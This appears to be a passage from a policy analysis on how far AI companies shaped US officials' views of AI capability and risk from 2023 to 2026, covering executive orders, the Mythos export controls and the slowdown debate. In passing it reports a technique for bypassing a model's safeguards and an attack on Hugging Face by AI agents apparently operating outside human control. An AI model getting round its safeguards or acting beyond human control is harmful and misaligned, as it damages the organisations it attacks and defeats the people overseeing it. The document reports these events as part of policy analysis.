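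1. **Officials' own accounts.** An official may be the only person who knows what changed their mind. But officials also have reasons to flatter themselves, and reporters often quote them anonymously.
2. **Surveys and interviews.** These could show how common a belief is. The interviews by Wei and colleagues are the nearest thing to this, but they mostly concerned companies' methods, not officials' beliefs.
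3. **Official texts that repeat company claims.** Shared wording may mean that officials listened to a company, that the company copied the officials, or that both borrowed from someone else.
4. **Timing.** If a government acts soon after a company speaks, the company may have caused the action, but so may anything else that happened that month.

The table applies this ranking to four cases.

| Case | Did officials accept that AI was powerful? | Did they accept that it was dangerous? | What they did | Best evidence of what persuaded them |
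|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order and the Bletchley summit, 2023 | Yes | Yes | A US reporting duty; an international declaration with no enforceable duty | An aide's account of what Biden had seen |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, as a national security problem | Faster construction and fewer rules; government testing with no duty on developers | The plan's references to the administration's earlier statements |
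| Executive order and action against Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, mainly for cyberattacks | Voluntary review, then a temporary block on two models | Mostly anonymous accounts of officials' alarm |
| Refusal to slow down, September 2026 | Yes | Trump dismissed the gravest dangers; his Treasury secretary took some seriously | No slowdown, but safety talks with China | Both men's public explanations |

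### October 2023: Biden's order and the Bletchley summit

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. He wanted to address AI's risks "without unduly reducing its benefits" (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). He used a Cold War law on defense production to make developers tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. The rule was binding but gave officials no power to stop a release. Altman and Amodei had both asked earlier that year for the government to have that power, though it would probably have required an act of Congress.

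Two days later, Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, the European Union and more than 20 other governments signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press what had alarmed the president about AI. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is an AI. Reed's account is good evidence by the ranking above, and it suggests that demonstrations and fiction mattered. But Reed may have left out influences that make a less interesting story than a film, such as staff briefings. Biden had also dropped in on a White House meeting in May 2023 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic,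 Google and Microsoft.

For Britain, the evidence of company influence is mainly timing. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on May 24, 2023, and announced the summit about two weeks later. Between those dates, the three executives and many leading academics signed the statement on extinction. The timing is consistent with Sunak having been persuaded by the companies, the academics or his own advisers.

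### July 2025: the AI Action Plan

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, the three officials who introduced the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote that the AI race "is America's to win." They wanted the country to have the most powerful AI systems in the world. The plan also acknowledged that frontier models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. It assigned CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to test for these dangers but did not require developers to submit their models.

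Much of the plan matched what companies had requested in March, including faster permits for data centers and support for open models. But the administration had taken its position before the companies wrote. In their introduction, Kratsios and colleagues cited Trump's executive order of January 23, 2025 and Vance's speech in Paris on February 11. The White House then asked companies how to sustain American dominance, so those that replied in the same terms may have been repeating the officials' message.

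Requests on which the administration had not already taken a position are better tests of influence. OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted a guarantee that training on copyrighted data would count as fair use. The plan did not include one, although Trump spoke in favor of the idea on the day he launched the plan. Anthropic wanted to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. The administration had restricted those sales in April but said in July that it would allow them again. Some officials argued that China should depend on American chips, which is a reasonable policy if the contest will last for decades. The policy is much harder to defend if powerful AI might arrive in late 2026, as Anthropic had told the White House, so the people who decided to allow the sales had probably not accepted Anthropic's date.

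### June 2026: alarm over Mythos

The clearest account of officials becoming frightened is a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report on arguments inside the White House, summarized in Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026). Anthropic's preview and gradual release of its Mythos model set off days of round-the-clock calls among senior officials, one of whom called it a "red flashing light". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-enabled cyberattacks could destabilize the banking system.

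In May, officials prepared an executive order on government review of new models. The White House had already invited AI executives to the signing, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Then David Sacks persuaded Trump to drop the order, which angered Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. They pushed for a reduced version, which Trump signed on June 2.

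The draft order let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before a company gave it to other trusted partners. The signed order cut this to 30 days, while some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Those officials therefore got most of the cut they wanted. Successful lobbying could explain this, but so could a compromise between Sacks and Bessent.

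In the order, which appears as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". He told agencies to take these steps:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide which models were capable enough for the order to cover.
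- Developers of those models could volunteer them for government review before release.
- The Treasury would help set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair.

The order ruled out using this section to create a mandatory licence for AI models. Its threshold depended only on hacking ability, although Anthropic had been warning officials about biological weapons since 2023. Officials seem to have acted on the danger they could see in an existing model, not on the dangers that companies had forecast. But the Journal reported that White House discussions also touched on biological weapons.

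On June 12, ten days after signing the order, the administration nevertheless told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Chen (2026) in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone but called the government's reasoning wrong. A senior official blamed the restrictions on the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

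The dispute concerned a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. A source at the company told Reuters that the software flaws found with this technique were already known and fixed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and work with the government on future models. He kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement (Reuters, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026).

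On this occasion, officials were more alarmed than Anthropic, the company that had done the most to warn them, which does not fit a simple version of either critique. Anthropic told officials they had overestimated a particular danger. It had a commercial reason to say so, but a company source's description of the flaws is not enough evidence to judge who was right.

The episode is still the best evidence in the four cases that a company changed officials' minds. But Anthropic changed them by building a model that could find serious flaws and then limiting who could use it. Its earlier essays and testimony had not led to days of emergency calls. Restricting a release is also a way to warn officials, and it gives them a reason to take the warning seriously because the company is holding back a product it could sell.

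Officials had done little to prepare. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government had not hired the experts it needed because there had been "some dismissiveness of the risks", PYMNTS reported. He called the result an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the voluntary program had become an involuntary licensing regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reached a similar conclusion after the administration reportedly completed the program's rules in August and declined to publish them.

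Khan's criticism supports half of the deflation critique, since it suggests that officials worried too little before Mythos. But he did not blame companies for this, and Sacks, the official who most clearly resisted the order, was a technology investor working in the White House.

### September 2026: the race as a reason not to pause

Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, 2026, and Altman agreed the same day. When reporters asked Trump about it at his golf resort in Ireland on September 13, he said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). The next day, he called the warnings "a hoax" during a live call to a conference where Jensen Huang of Nvidia was speaking. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that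 Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them.

Trump accepted what the companies said about AI's capability but rejected what they said about its risk. His reason resembles the inflation critique, because he suspected the companies' motives for describing AI as so dangerous. Sacks, who had made the charge of regulatory capture, also told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

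Bessent's position is more revealing because he took some of the dangers seriously. He had worried about the banks and pushed for the June order. Yet on September 8, he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Axios reported. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. OpenAI's chief scientist had just called for a slowdown, and Amodei's essay came out four days later. Bessent had already said in June that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

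In Bessent's argument, the urgency of advancing AI capabilities outweighs the urgency of reducing AI risks. The more an official thinks depends on leading in AI, the more harmful a pause seems. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an official believes that a six-month pause by the United States alone would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 7 percent, but raise the chance that China takes a decisive lead from 20 percent to 30 percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the official should refuse to pause, because pausing would lower one risk by 3 percentage points and raise the other by 10.

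Persuading this official that AI is even more powerful would not help. If both outcomes became twice as bad, the comparison would come out the same way. Two other corrections could change the decision:

- **The danger is greater.** If a pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 30 percent to 15 percent, it would remove 15 points of risk and add 10, so pausing would be better.
- **China would pause too.** If China's chance of taking the lead stayed at 20 percent, even the original 3-point reduction would be worth having.

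The first correction fails if the official thinks that losing the race is much worse than a catastrophe. If losing is five times as bad, the extra 10 points of risk of losing count as 50, far more than the 15 points of catastrophe risk that the pause removes. Bessent's phrase about nothing else mattering suggests such a weighting. An official who holds that view can believe every warning that companies publish and still refuse to slow down.

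The second correction depends on what China would do, and the early signs supported Bessent. Chinese state media called the American companies' proposal a strategy to contain China, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. China's foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering", Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. But Bessent's remark is a much weaker answer to what Amodei had proposed, which was coordination between countries rather than a pause by the United States alone.

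The administration did talk to China. Before a September meeting with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent told Curi and Caputo that he was open to discussing "shared risks". In November, he described a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange ways of testing advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue included no commitment to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). These talks are consistent with Bessent's view that AI is dangerous enough to discuss with a rival but that slowing down would be worse, and not with Trump's description of the danger as a hoax.

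### Did companies teach officials the race argument?

For at least two years, AI companies, including OpenAI, had cited competition with China to argue against regulation. By September 2026, officials were using the same argument against OpenAI's chief executive, possibly because the companies had persuaded them of it.

That may be part of the explanation, but the rivalry with China is older than the companies' lobbying about it. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Military planners and trade officials had their own reasons to worry about China. The companies may only have made AI seem more important to a contest that officials already wanted to win.

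Events in September 2026 also suggest that officials did not simply take their beliefs from the leading AI companies. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked officials to slow down, but Trump and Bessent did not become more willing to do so. Perhaps officials mainly accept company messages that support what they already want. This is only a rough test, because industry leaders disagreed with one another. Huang dismissed the risks as overblown, though he probably did not give Trump the idea on their call, since Trump had dismissed fears of extinction several days earlier.

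It is harder to tell what Congress believed because its hundreds of members hold different views. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* argued that companies can propose sweeping policies, expect them to fail and "still claim they warned Washington." Legislators may have believed such warnings but lacked the votes to act on them, so inaction does not show that they were unconcerned.

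### Where else officials learned about AI

Officials had several other sources of information, and most of them pointed in the same direction as at least one company message.

The Journal reported that the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 deepened White House fears about models operating outside human control. In *Push for AI regulation mounts*, Kahn (2026) similarly explained the public's reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation. Better-known people had issued warnings before, but by September many people had read about rogue agents.

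Kahn also thought people's own experience with AI agents had made the warnings more believable. Officials may have had less of this experience with the strongest models. In June 2026, technology leaders at federal agencies complained that the White House had not clearly told them how to get and use Mythos (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*).

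OpenAI and Anthropic had given the Commerce Department's testers early access to models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. The NSA and the CIA also contributed to White House discussions of how hostile governments might use AI against power grids and water systems. Officials could learn about a model's abilities from these agencies without relying on a company's description.

Officials who doubted the companies could find respectable support among independent researchers, from Bengio or METR for expecting rapid progress, or from Narayanan and Kapoor for expecting slow effects.

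These sources make it hard to isolate the effect of company messages. Suppose an official read Amodei's testimony in 2023, used a chatbot in 2024, heard an intelligence briefing in 2025 and learned about Hugging Face in 2026. If the official is worried by then, any of the four could be the cause, and the official may not know which.

The sources also depend on the companies. Government testers in a voluntary program see only the models that developers hand over, METR needs permission to work inside Anthropic, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. Companies can therefore affect what officials believe by deciding who may examine a model and when, even if they never send officials an argument. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence may have affected officials' beliefs more than another essay by Amodei would have.

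A few people also made many of the decisions. Wiles coordinated AI policy across the administration for eight months before she left her post, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. Sacks stopped the May order by persuading one man. The views of "officials" on AI in 2026 may often have been the views of Trump, Wiles, Bessent and Sacks. Their calendars, briefing papers and messages from April and May would reveal more about the companies' influence than a large survey of civil servants.
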